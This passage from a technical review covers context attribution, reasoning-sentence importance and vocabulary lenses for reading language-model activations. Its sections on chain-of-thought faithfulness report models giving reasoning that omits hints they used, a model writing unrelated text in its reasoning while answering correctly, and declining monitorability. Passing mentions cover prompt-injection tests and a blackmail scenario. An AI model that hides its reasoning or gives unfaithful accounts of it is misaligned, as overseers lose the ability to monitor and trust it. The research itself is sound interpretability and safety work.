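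Prompt injection attacks provide a test with a known right answer. Someone hides an instruction in a document, and if the model follows it, ContextCite should give that instruction the top score. It did so in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, where the samples were small, it did so in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 attacks optimised by an algorithm. In one of the misses, the injected text was meant to make the model refuse to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, but ContextCite gave the top score to a sentence about a war protester who had set himself on fire. This was right, because the model refused even without the injected text.

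The method's developers estimate that attributing an answer this way takes 32 times as much computation as generating it. The 32 runs can happen in parallel, and the same runs work for every statement in the answer. Leaving out one sentence at a time would take 42 runs for a typical Hotpot QA question, so the saving there is modest, but it is large for the longest article in TyDi QA, which has 872 sentences.

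Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie. A change in the output may then come from this new meaning rather than the lost fact.

### Learning to predict deletions from attention

Running the model 32 times for every answer is too expensive for routine use. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduce the cost with a method called AT2, which goes back to attention weights but learns from ablations which heads to trust. It gives each head $h$ a coefficient $\theta_h$ and computes the score of a passage $s$ as

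$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s)$$

Here $a_h(s)$ is the head's attention weight on the passage, summed over the passage's tokens and averaged over the answer's tokens. The researchers learned the coefficients from 2,000 training examples. For each example, they blocked attention to random sets of tokens 32 times, and they adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores tracked the changes in the answer's logit.

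Training takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. ContextCite needs 32 runs per answer, so the trained method uses less compute in total after about 2,000 answers. However, each language model needs its own coefficients.

In an account of a football match, for example, one head of Phi-3.5-mini put high weight on the distances 27, 21 and 25, which the model then listed in its answer. Two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words, and the average over all heads gave the highest score to an apparently arbitrary token. Over 400 examples from each dataset, the learned combination was clearly more accurate than average attention and about as accurate as fitting a separate linear model to each answer with many ablations. It did about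 as well when trained on a general collection of examples as when trained on examples from the task itself.

This result is relevant to the dispute over attention as explanation. It shows that attention weights can predict the effect of deleting a passage, but only after someone has run deletions to learn which heads to count. AT2 still adds up a separate score for each passage, so it can't represent redundancy between passages any better than ContextCite can.

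### Which reasoning sentences steer the answer

A model's own output also becomes earlier text. If it writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may depend on the first rather than on the document. In that case, ContextCite would find no source for the second sentence, because it deletes only parts of the document. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so this is normal for them. AT2 can score the reasoning sentences along with the document, and its developers tested this on a small reasoning model from DeepSeek.

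The older way to test how much a reasoning sentence affects the answer is to interrupt the model just before the sentence and again just after it, each time adding words such as "Therefore, the final answer is" to force an answer, and then compare the two answers. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Anchors* that this test undervalues early sentences. Suppose sentence 10 sets out a plan and sentence 60 carries out the decisive step. Interrupting the model at sentence 10 produces a wrong answer with or without the plan, because the model has not yet reached that step.

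Their alternative lets the model finish. They cut the reasoning just before a sentence, have the model continue to the end 100 times, and compare the final answers with those of 100 continuations that keep the sentence. Left to continue on its own, the model often writes nearly the same sentence again, so they count only the continuations that begin with a clearly different one. The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If 80% of the continuations with the sentence end in the right answer, 20% end in one particular wrong answer, and the shares without it are 30% and 70%, the importance is

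$$0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.8} + 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.2} \approx 0.58$$

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10 mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, using one correct and one incorrect solution for each. Solutions averaged 144 sentences, so analysing every sentence in one solution of that length would take over 14,000 continuations. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps mattered more than sentences that recalled facts or calculated, although calculations made up a third of all sentences. Calculations had ranked highest when the model was forced to give an answer. The two results are compatible because the calculation produces the answer, but the model will nearly always do that calculation once it has a plan.

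In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, steadily declined. In sentence 13 the model set out to convert the number to decimal, and the share rose sharply, but the forced-answer test did not detect this reversal.

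The researchers also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. In the binary problem, this linked the doubt about "20 bits" in sentence 12 to sentence 43, which states that the two results disagree, and to sentence 66, which explains the mistake. Across all 20 solutions, the rank correlation between this measure and the resampling one averaged only 0.20 (0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because the measures capture different things and resampling is noisy, but it is too low for either measure to replace the other. They also acknowledge that the museum problem can occur in reasoning. If the model would have reached the same result by another route, removing either route alone changes nothing.

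### Hints that models use without mentioning

Ablation shows whether written reasoning affects the answer, but not whether the reasoning reveals what led to the answer. Researchers usually study the second question by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, note the model's choice, and ask again with an added line that favours a different option. Comparing the two answers is in effect an ablation of the added line. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) used the line "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by an option drawn at random from those the model had not chosen. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the experimenter checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

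Early experiments with both tests found unfaithful reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes 2023 work in which Turpin and colleagues showed that models justified answers that actually came from superficial cues in the prompt. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that models could still give the correct answer.

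Later models that were trained to reason do better, but unevenly. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, though it used only one kind of hint on one set of questions. It also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, where the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, so a single honesty rate for a model would mean little. The low figure is also hard to interpret, because if a helpful hint points to an answer the model would have reached anyway, the model may not have used the hint at all.

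*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also reason unfaithfully on naturally worded questions, where experimenters have planted nothing. Some models had a systematic bias that never appeared in their reasoning, and others took clearly illogical shortcuts to a solution. Unfaithful reasoning was less common in reasoning models, but it still occurred.

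One objection to the hint test is that models often vary their answers from one run to the next. Suppose a model changes its answer 12% of the time without any hint, with the changes spread evenly over three other options. It would then switch to the hinted option 4% of the time by chance. If it switches to that option 24% of the time with the hint, about one in six of those switches would have happened anyway, and the experimenter would wrongly penalize the model for not mentioning the hint.

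Second, a model may still be using its written reasoning when that reasoning doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that searching for the hint's wording can mislead in the other direction, since a model may mention a hint that had no influence. For instance, a hint might lead the model to write different steps, and the answer might then depend on those steps. Deleting either the hint or the steps would change the answer, so the model would be using the reasoning even though it is an incomplete account.

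### GPT-6 Astra and the position in 2026

An incomplete account is a practical problem for anyone who reads a model's reasoning to detect misbehaviour. Researchers therefore also measure monitorability, the degree to which an observer can infer from the reasoning what the model did and why. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

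OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model reads only Astra's chain of thought. In one group of tests, something in the task is changed, for example by adding a hint, and the second model judges whether the change influenced Astra's answer. In other tests, the second model judges which steps Astra took, or whether Astra cheated. To limit the effect of answers that switch by chance, OpenAI does not report a hint-type result if fewer than 10% of the cases show a detectable effect.

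On average, Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of reasoning and more often left them empty or almost empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed for longer chains. In two tests it did not, and one of those used health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of the opinion. However, Astra's final answers to these questions cited the opinion more often than Sol's did.

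Astra also has more control over what its chain of thought contains. When told to avoid certain words in its reasoning, for example, it complied in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one case, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which concerned a historical official. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of tasks Astra can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

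OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be largely confined to tasks that the model can do without writing anything down. OpenAI also notes that its findings come largely from tests that push the model to evade monitoring. This caveat applies to the evasion results, but the decline also appeared in the tests with hints, which did not instruct the model to evade monitoring.

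### What the model made of the passage

Deleting a passage can show that the output depends on it, but not what the model computed from it. Deleting "that spins webs" from the sentence about the animal's legs will presumably make "8" less likely. That would happen if the model had inferred "spider" and looked up the number of legs, but also if training had simply tied the word "webs" to the number 8. Paraphrases narrow the possibilities. If "that catches flies in silk" also leads to "8", a bare link to the word "webs" becomes less likely, but the model might have a separate link for "silk". Deletion can't directly test whether the model inferred "spider", because that word isn't in the text to delete.

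The same limit applies to written reasoning. Astra's lines about the desk and the mug contain nothing about the official, and deleting any of them would probably not change the answer. Any work the model did to find the name happened in its activations.

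## Translating internal states into words with vocabulary lenses

If a model infers "spider" from "the animal that spins webs", the residual stream should carry some trace of the inference, and looking for it with a vocabulary lens takes little compute. A vocabulary lens converts an activation into a ranked list of tokens, using the output matrix that the model applies after its last layer. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens differ in what they do to the activation before applying that matrix.

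### The logit lens

Before it applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$, a model normalises the residual stream, which brings the vector to a standard length. The matrix has one row per token, and a token's score (its logit) is the dot product of its row with the vector. In 2020, a blogger known as nostalgebraist proposed doing the same to the activation $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer $\ell$, as if no layers remained:

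$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to its intermediate states, requires no training. It works to the extent that an intermediate layer already represents a concept in the direction it will have at the output. This is often roughly true in later layers, because each layer adds to the residual stream without replacing it.

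A toy case with two dimensions and two tokens shows how the logit lens can fail. Let the output rows be (1, 0) for "the" and (0, 1) for "spider", and let the activation at a middle layer be $h = (1, 0)$. Without normalisation, the scores are 1 for "the" and 0 for "spider", so the logit lens puts "the" first with a probability of about 0.73. But if the remaining layers rotate every vector by a quarter turn, $h$ becomes (0, 1) and the model outputs "spider" instead.

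Belrose and colleagues documented such failures in 2023. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), they found that activations differ more the further apart their layers are, and that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and biased towards some tokens. It fails entirely on BLOOM and OPT, two families of open models.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, adds a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

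$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Training on ordinary text adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. In the toy case, training would find the quarter turn.

The final output predicts the next token, so this training rewards anything in the activation that helps to guess that token. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers one prompt with "red", which it reaches by way of "Mars". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way up the stack onward, with "Mars" lower in the list, if it appears at all. A reader would conclude that the model knew the answer from the start and took no steps to reach it.

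In the earliest layers, the tuned lens hardly uses the activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 study that introduced the Jacobian lens, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, compared the tuned and logit lenses in these layers. The matrix $A_\ell$ was practically the identity, which leaves the activation unchanged, and almost all the difference between the two readouts came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text.

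### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues obtain their map by measuring how the output responds to small changes in the activation. Changing one entry of the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ shifts the final residual stream at that position and at every later one. As long as the change is tiny, doubling it doubles the shift, so a single table of numbers can describe the relationship. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the shift in entry $i$ of the final vector per unit of change in entry $j$ of the activation. Mathematicians call this table a Jacobian matrix. The lens uses its average over source positions $t$, over the current and later positions $t'$, and over about 1,000 prompts. With $z_{t'}$ for the final residual stream at position $t'$, the average is

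$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t,\; t' \ge t}{\text{average}}\; \frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then proceeds as the logit lens does:

$$\text{Jacobian lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

In the toy case, $J$ is the quarter turn:

$$J h = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

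"Spider" now scores 1 and "the" scores 0. Setting $J$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens back.

Averaging over texts separates the words a concept generally makes the model likely to say from what the model does with the concept in one text. Suppose that strengthening the "spider" part of an activation raises the score of the word "spider" by 0.5 in each of ten texts. In one of them, a question about legs, it also raises "8" by 2, but it doesn't affect "8" in the other nine. A Jacobian from the question about legs alone would rank "8" above "spider". Over all ten texts, the average effect is 0.2 for "8" and 0.5 for "spider", so the lens ranks the concept above its use in that one question. Counting effects on later positions also helps identify the concept, because a model often represents a concept well before it has reason to mention it.

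Each token also has its own direction in the residual stream, called its Jacobian-lens vector, which is the corresponding row of $W_U J_\ell$. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that, despite the averaging, a small step along this vector raises the token's final score more, on average across contexts, than a step of the same length in any other direction.

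Computing the matrix takes fairly little compute. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, can trace one entry of the final vector back to every earlier activation in a single pass. The full computation takes one such pass per dimension and prompt, or 2,560 passes per prompt for Gemma 3-4B. Gurnee and colleagues used sequences of 128 tokens, and in their tests 10 sequences were enough to beat the other two lenses, while more brought modest gains. Each sequence contains 8,256 pairs of a source position and an equal or later target position, which helps explain why so few were enough. For Sonnet 4.5 they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier.

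| Lens | Map applied before the output matrix | Where the map comes from | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | None | Not needed | Noise in earlier layers |
| Tuned | A matrix and a constant for each layer | Training to match the final output | Gives the answer in place of the steps |
| Jacobian | A matrix for each layer | Averaged effects of small changes | Poor prediction of the next token |

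### Why a trained map skips the steps

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both replace the remaining layers with a simple map, but only the tuned lens can jump to the answer. Suppose a number $x$ measures how strongly an activation represents "spider", $x$ is always 0 or 1 on real text, and later layers write "8" whenever $x$ exceeds 0.5. The tuned lens fits a line to these cases, from "no 8" at $x = 0$ to "8" at $x = 1$, so it converts "spider" into "8" before the model has carried out that step. The Jacobian lens doesn't, because a tiny change in $x$ from either value doesn't cross the threshold, which makes the Jacobian zero.

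The example depends on $x$ staying away from the threshold. If $x$ followed a bell curve, some texts would lie close to 0.5, where a tiny change has a very large effect, and the average effect would equal the slope of the fitted line. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) use a theorem of Charles Stein to show more generally that if activations have a Gaussian distribution, the averaged Jacobian equals the slope of the least-squares linear fit.

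Real activations are not Gaussian, so the two slopes differ. Yan and colleagues count this difference as an error of the Jacobian lens, but it may help someone looking for intermediate steps, as it does in the example. The lens also has a second error, because no linear map can reproduce the curvature of the remaining layers. In the open model Qwen3-8B, both errors were smaller in layers closer to the output, which may be why the Jacobian lens is of little use in early layers.

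A trained map also learns correlations that aren't causal. If later layers fetch "8" from another position whenever a text is about spiders, the map learns to read "8" from an activation that represents "spider", even though changing that activation would not affect the "8".

### Following a sum through the layers

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which the model correctly completed with 49. It has to compute 4 + 17 = 21, then 21 × 2 = 42, then 42 + 7 = 49, but it writes only 49. At the last token of the prompt, they recorded the rank of 21, 42 and 49 in the Jacobian lens's output at each layer.

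Layer numbers here are percentages of the model's depth, from 0 to 100. Through roughly the first third, none of the three numbers (21, 42 and 49) ranked highly. Then all three climbed together until around layer 71, where they separated. They reached the top of the list in the order the sum requires: 21 first, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

The order in which 21, 42 and 49 appear would be hard to explain if the lens merely listed numbers that fit the prompt. Patching experiments, which copy activations from one run into another, pointed to the same depths. How sharply the stages separate is less certain, because the study sampled 25 layers, about four percentage points of depth apart, and 21 and 42 appear only two sampled layers apart. The readout also relies on the model having a single token for each of these numbers. Many other models write numbers digit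 by digit, so they have no "21" token for the lens to show.

### Choosing the layer, the position and the form of the answer

A lens gives a separate list for every layer and position, so a prompt of 100 tokens read at 25 layers produces 2,500 lists. In Sonnet 4.5, the lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and show the next token in the last few. Researchers usually read the layers in between, from about 38% to 92% of the depth.

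When prompted to "Count to five and introspect deeply", the model output a plain count. But in the middle layers, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the final few layers, the lens showed the next token of the count instead.

Lenses often work best at an unexpected token position. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) looked for an object's name in text readouts from models that produce both text and images. At the first layer examined, the name was rarely among the ten most likely tokens. At later positions, usually tokens that belong to the chat format, the logit and Jacobian lenses found it for most questions put to the model SenseNova-U1. But these results use the best position for each question, and checking many positions raises the chance of finding the name at one of them. A monitor that has to use a position chosen in advance would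 probably find the name less often.

A ranked list is useful when the researcher doesn't know which concepts to expect. A simpler way to test for one known concept is to take the dot product of the activation with that token's Jacobian-lens vector and check whether it exceeds a threshold. Researchers often add up these scores over a list of related words, and the result can depend on which words they choose. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used Jacobian-lens scores to predict whether a specially trained model would write a certain marker. The median AUC (a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance) was 0.531 with one published readout and 0.717 with a longer word list.

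Ranked lists tend to be redundant. Suppose the lens vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "spider", (0.8, 0.6, 0) for "spiders" and (0, 0, 1) for "eight", and the activation is (2, 0, 1). The scores are 2, 1.6 and 1, so the top two entries are two forms of one word. A sparse decomposition instead writes the activation as a weighted sum of a few lens vectors. Here, 2 × "spider" + 1 × "eight" equals the activation, so "spiders" is not needed.

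This decomposition also defines the J-space. A vocabulary contains far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, about 262,000 against 2,560 in Gemma 3-4B, so it is usually possible to write any activation as a mixture of lens vectors if the mixture may be long enough. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the number of vectors to $k$, typically at most 25, and allow only positive amounts. The J-space at a layer consists of all the points that such a mixture can produce:

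$$\left\{\, \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i \;:\; |S| \le k,\; c_i \ge 0 \,\right\}$$

Here $v_i$ is the lens vector of token $i$, and $S$ is the set of tokens in the mixture. Each choice of tokens gives a cone, and the J-space is the union of all these cones. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to that activation. This component explains less than a tenth of the activation's variance beyond what random vectors would explain, so a Jacobian lens can't list most of what is in the residual stream.

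### Concepts without a one-token name

Lenses can only give single tokens, but the names of many concepts span several. In a test where Claude had the opportunity to blackmail someone, the Jacobian lens showed "black" and "ext", presumably the beginnings of "blackmail" and "extortion". A reader who doesn't already suspect blackmail may take "black" to mean the colour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes the same point about "photo", which could be the start of "photoperiodism" or of many other words.

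Gurnee and colleagues tried to detect words that span several tokens by building a template lens for about 12,700 common words. Claude wrote short passages leading up to each word without using it. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of those passages and compared them with the averages for the other words to get a vector for each word. This lens found "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" in full, and its success rate stayed about the same for words of one to four tokens, whereas the Jacobian lens got sharply worse as words got longer. But someone has to choose the words in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model. The template lens is also built from texts in which the word comes next, and like the tuned lens it sometimes gives the answer too early.

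Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, start from the fragments that an ordinary lens provides. Their method, Concept Lens, works in three steps:

1. Take tokens from the lens's ranking as possible beginnings, show the model the prompt together with each one, and let it complete the phrase.
2. Place each candidate phrase in a fixed text that tells the model to remember it and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The activations over that last sentence, minus their usual values, provide a vector for the phrase.
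3. Rank the candidates together with ordinary tokens by how closely their vectors agree in direction with the original activation, after passing both through the lens.

One prompt described the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and the expected answer was "event horizon". The Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth, while Concept Lens ranked "black hole" first. Across 2,400 such prompts and five open models, Concept Lens ranked the right phrase in the top ten at one or more middle layers in 36.6% of cases, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. With the R-lens, a related method, the figure was 54.5%.

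Most failures came from the first step. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the lens. In the first step, the model also has the prompt in its context when it completes the phrases, so it may work out "black hole" from the prompt instead of the activation. These percentages don't measure that weakness, and only the comparison in the third step links the phrase to the activation.

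### Lists without grammar, and lists without sense

A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. The list would look the same whether the model represented that spiders have eight legs or that there are eight spiders. In a prompt about several people and their possessions, a lens could list all the names and objects correctly without showing who owns what. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that models organise these contents in some richer way, which a flat list of tokens would not capture.

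At some positions, even in the middle layers, the top tokens make no sense to a human reader. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these lists reflect noise in the average, concepts without a one-token name, or content that nobody has recognised, and they haven't measured how often such lists appear. The same question arises on a larger scale in the early layers, which may contain nothing the model could put into words, or may contain such content in a form the averaged Jacobian can't translate. Yan and colleagues found that the error grows with distance from the output, which makes the second possibility more plausible but doesn't rule out the first.

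An unreadable list is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers several times, notes that this lens is derived from the model's local behaviour rather than trained. Where the lens fails, the cause may therefore be how the model is built rather than a missing concept.

Averaging over many contexts may hide content if a concept has different effects in different kinds of text. The J++-lens, a variant in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with separate weights.

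### How often the lenses find a known step

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts, covering factual chains, associations, translation, arithmetic, rhyme and misspelt words. For each prompt, they knew an intermediate word that the model should compute but that appears neither in the prompt nor as the predicted output. A lens succeeded if this word was among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, and they combined the results for many values of $k$ into one score.

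The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on factual chains and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last. It found almost nothing on associations and rhymes because it predicts the token after the reading position, which in those two sets was a full stop or a line break.

In the prompt about Mars, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The Jacobian lens also performed better in interventions on the lens vectors.

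The order reversed when the lenses were used to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every layer, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a merit, arguing that a lens can predict the output well without showing the computation behind it. The argument is reasonable, but it means that next-token accuracy can't be used to check whether a Jacobian lens works.

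These tests also suited the lenses because every target word was a single token and the experimenters knew which word to look for. Someone reading a new prompt has to notice the relevant word among dozens of others, and the scores are weak evidence of how often readers would manage this.

On another model, Minerva-7B, the Jacobian lens improved only slightly on the logit lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined prompts on which the model appeared to suppress something it represented internally. In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens identified 25 such prompts, and the logit lens identified 21 of those and no others. In the early layers, the Jacobian lens flagged six prompts that the logit lens missed, and the logit lens flagged four that the Jacobian lens missed. The study treats these early-layer differences as noise. For a quick look at later layers, the logit lens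 may well be enough.

### What goes into the average

Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each position in Qwen3-8B affects the final state at that position and at each later one. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total effect. In many of these pairs, a position affected its own final state or that of the next position. Others involved a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones.

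They then rebuilt the lens from only the strongest pairs. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which an expected intermediate word appeared in the top ten, and averaged this count over the same six kinds of task.

| Pairs of positions in the average | Places where an intermediate word appeared |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.0 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 |
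| Only a position's effect on itself | 17.1 |
| Only effects on other positions | 15.0 |

Dropping the weak pairs helped on average, though not on factual chains, where the count stayed at about 16. Yan and colleagues describe the work as still in progress. A lens can also score better on this measure by showing the same word in more places, without finding any words that the original lens missed.

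The last two rows are relevant to a disagreement about why the Jacobian lens works. An outside reviewer invited by Anthropic to comment on the original study concluded from its appendix that most of the lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from including effects on later positions. But in Qwen3-8B, a lens that left out these effects kept about nine tenths of the count. The two results come from different models and measures, so the role of later positions remains unsettled.

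### Replications on Qwen and GPT-2

The same reviewer and two collaborators rebuilt the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts of 128 tokens. They left out the first four positions of each prompt because the vectors there were unusually long. They report that they reproduced the findings they tested, and that a coding agent with access to the paper could do much of the replication.

They also found that the lens can show whole phrases in Qwen, because its vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens that each express one. After a line such as "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence", and shortly afterwards "song" or "poem". When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the Chinese tokens became much rarer. The model may have been working out what kind of text it was reading, although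 the researchers call the result preliminary. An English vocabulary has no single token for "what does it mean", so a model trained mainly on English could do the same without any lens showing it.

The reviewer recommends using the lens to generate hypotheses about what a model is doing, but is more doubtful about using it to confirm them. That seems right given the failures described above, especially since nobody has measured how often the lens shows a word that plays no part in the computation.

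A self-described beginner tried the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 small and medium, two much older models, and compared it with the logit lens on 60 prompts. The test measured how high each lens ranked the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. In the early layers of the small model, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the token thousands of places down, while the logit lens had it in the top 43.

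Much of this agrees with the original study, where the Jacobian lens was also the worst predictor of the next token. The attempt used far fewer prompts, but this probably doesn't explain the result, since going from 30 prompts to 150 hardly changed the outcome, and 10 had been enough for Sonnet 4.5. According to Belrose and colleagues, the logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

A second test, which is harder to dismiss, measured the probability each lens gave to the tokens up to five places ahead. This should favour the Jacobian lens, which is built from effects on later outputs. In the small model, however, it gave those tokens probabilities thousands of times lower than the logit lens did. One possible reason is that the Jacobian lens indicates what an activation would promote across many texts, not what will follow in this one. There is also no reason to expect its probabilities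 to be well calibrated. Still, the test leaves doubt about whether the method works on small models. A more relevant test would look for intermediate steps that GPT-2 can compute, but nobody has run it.

Details of the fitting also mattered a great deal on GPT-2, where leaving the first 32 positions out of the average improved the typical rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from a similar change on Sonnet 4.5, so a fitting method that works for one model may need adjusting for another.

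### Frequent tokens and controls

The GPT-2 tests also showed how a lens can score well for the wrong reason. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in each Jacobian, the lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine tokens came first across the 60 prompts, and all were filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often the right answer, so a lens that always shows them gets good ranks without revealing anything about the activation.

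Part of the bias came from the model's output stage, which both lenses share. A constant in it favours frequent tokens, and its effect on a token's score correlated at 0.66 with the log of the token's frequency. Removing the constant changed the ranks enormously for both lenses, but the logit lens still did better.

Comparing results with those for a control word is a simple safeguard. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studies whether a model that gives in to a majority still represents its original premise. It uses a lens to look for the names of people and places in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, identifying each name by the first tokens of its words. It counts a hit when one of these tokens is among the lens's top 100. It averages the hit rate over a range of layers fixed in advance and subtracts the rate for an unrelated name, so a name that the lens would have shown anyway adds little to the score.

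The study used existing lenses for Qwen and Llama from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools for open models. Neuronpedia's Gemma lens was fitted on the base model, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, so the researchers used 100 Wikipedia passages to fit a new lens on the version they were testing.

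## How much is held at once, what gets in, and how long it stays

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* combines lens readings from many layers and positions to estimate how deep in a Claude model readable content begins, how many concepts are active at once, and what makes a concept enter or leave. Most of these estimates depend on the Jacobian lens, so a flaw in the lens could distort them.

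### Where readable content begins and ends

Gurnee and colleagues set the limits of the readable band in Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, by comparing several statistics across the layers:

- How often the model's next token is among the lens's top tokens. This almost never happens in the early layers, becomes slowly more common in the middle and jumps in the last few.
- How strongly the scores favour a few tokens. In the first third of the layers, they look much like random noise.
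- How often the same token stays on top at nearby positions, compared with positions in shuffled order. The early layers are close to chance, and the middle layers are well above it.
- How the lens vectors of different words lie relative to one another. Layers with similar arrangements form an early, a middle and a late block.

All four change at about the same depth, but they aren't independent, because each uses the lens. In the early layers, the lens vectors for the whole vocabulary occupy only a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which makes it hard for the lens to tell words apart. The lower limit may therefore be the depth at which the lens starts to work.

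The borders between the three blocks are also less sharp than that division suggests. Gurnee and colleagues say that sampling only some of the layers exaggerates the sharpness, and that the change is more gradual in some models. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three invited commentaries, one of which is a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B led by Neel Nanda. In the replication, the layers formed similar blocks, but the middle one looked like two or three overlapping bands. Nanda is convinced that models keep intermediate results in some shared space. He is less sure of the finer claims about its layers and capacity, which he thinks may have other explanations or may not hold for other models.

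### Blended words

One experiment tests the lower limit without relying on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of the embeddings of two country names, for instance Japan and France:

$$e_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,e_{\text{Japan}} + \alpha\,e_{\text{France}}$$

They raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences and recorded the residual stream at the gap at every layer. Then they measured where the activation $h_\alpha$ lies along the line from the activation for pure Japan, $h_0$, to the one for pure France, $h_1$:

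$$s = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_0)\cdot(h_1 - h_0)}{\lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert^2}$$

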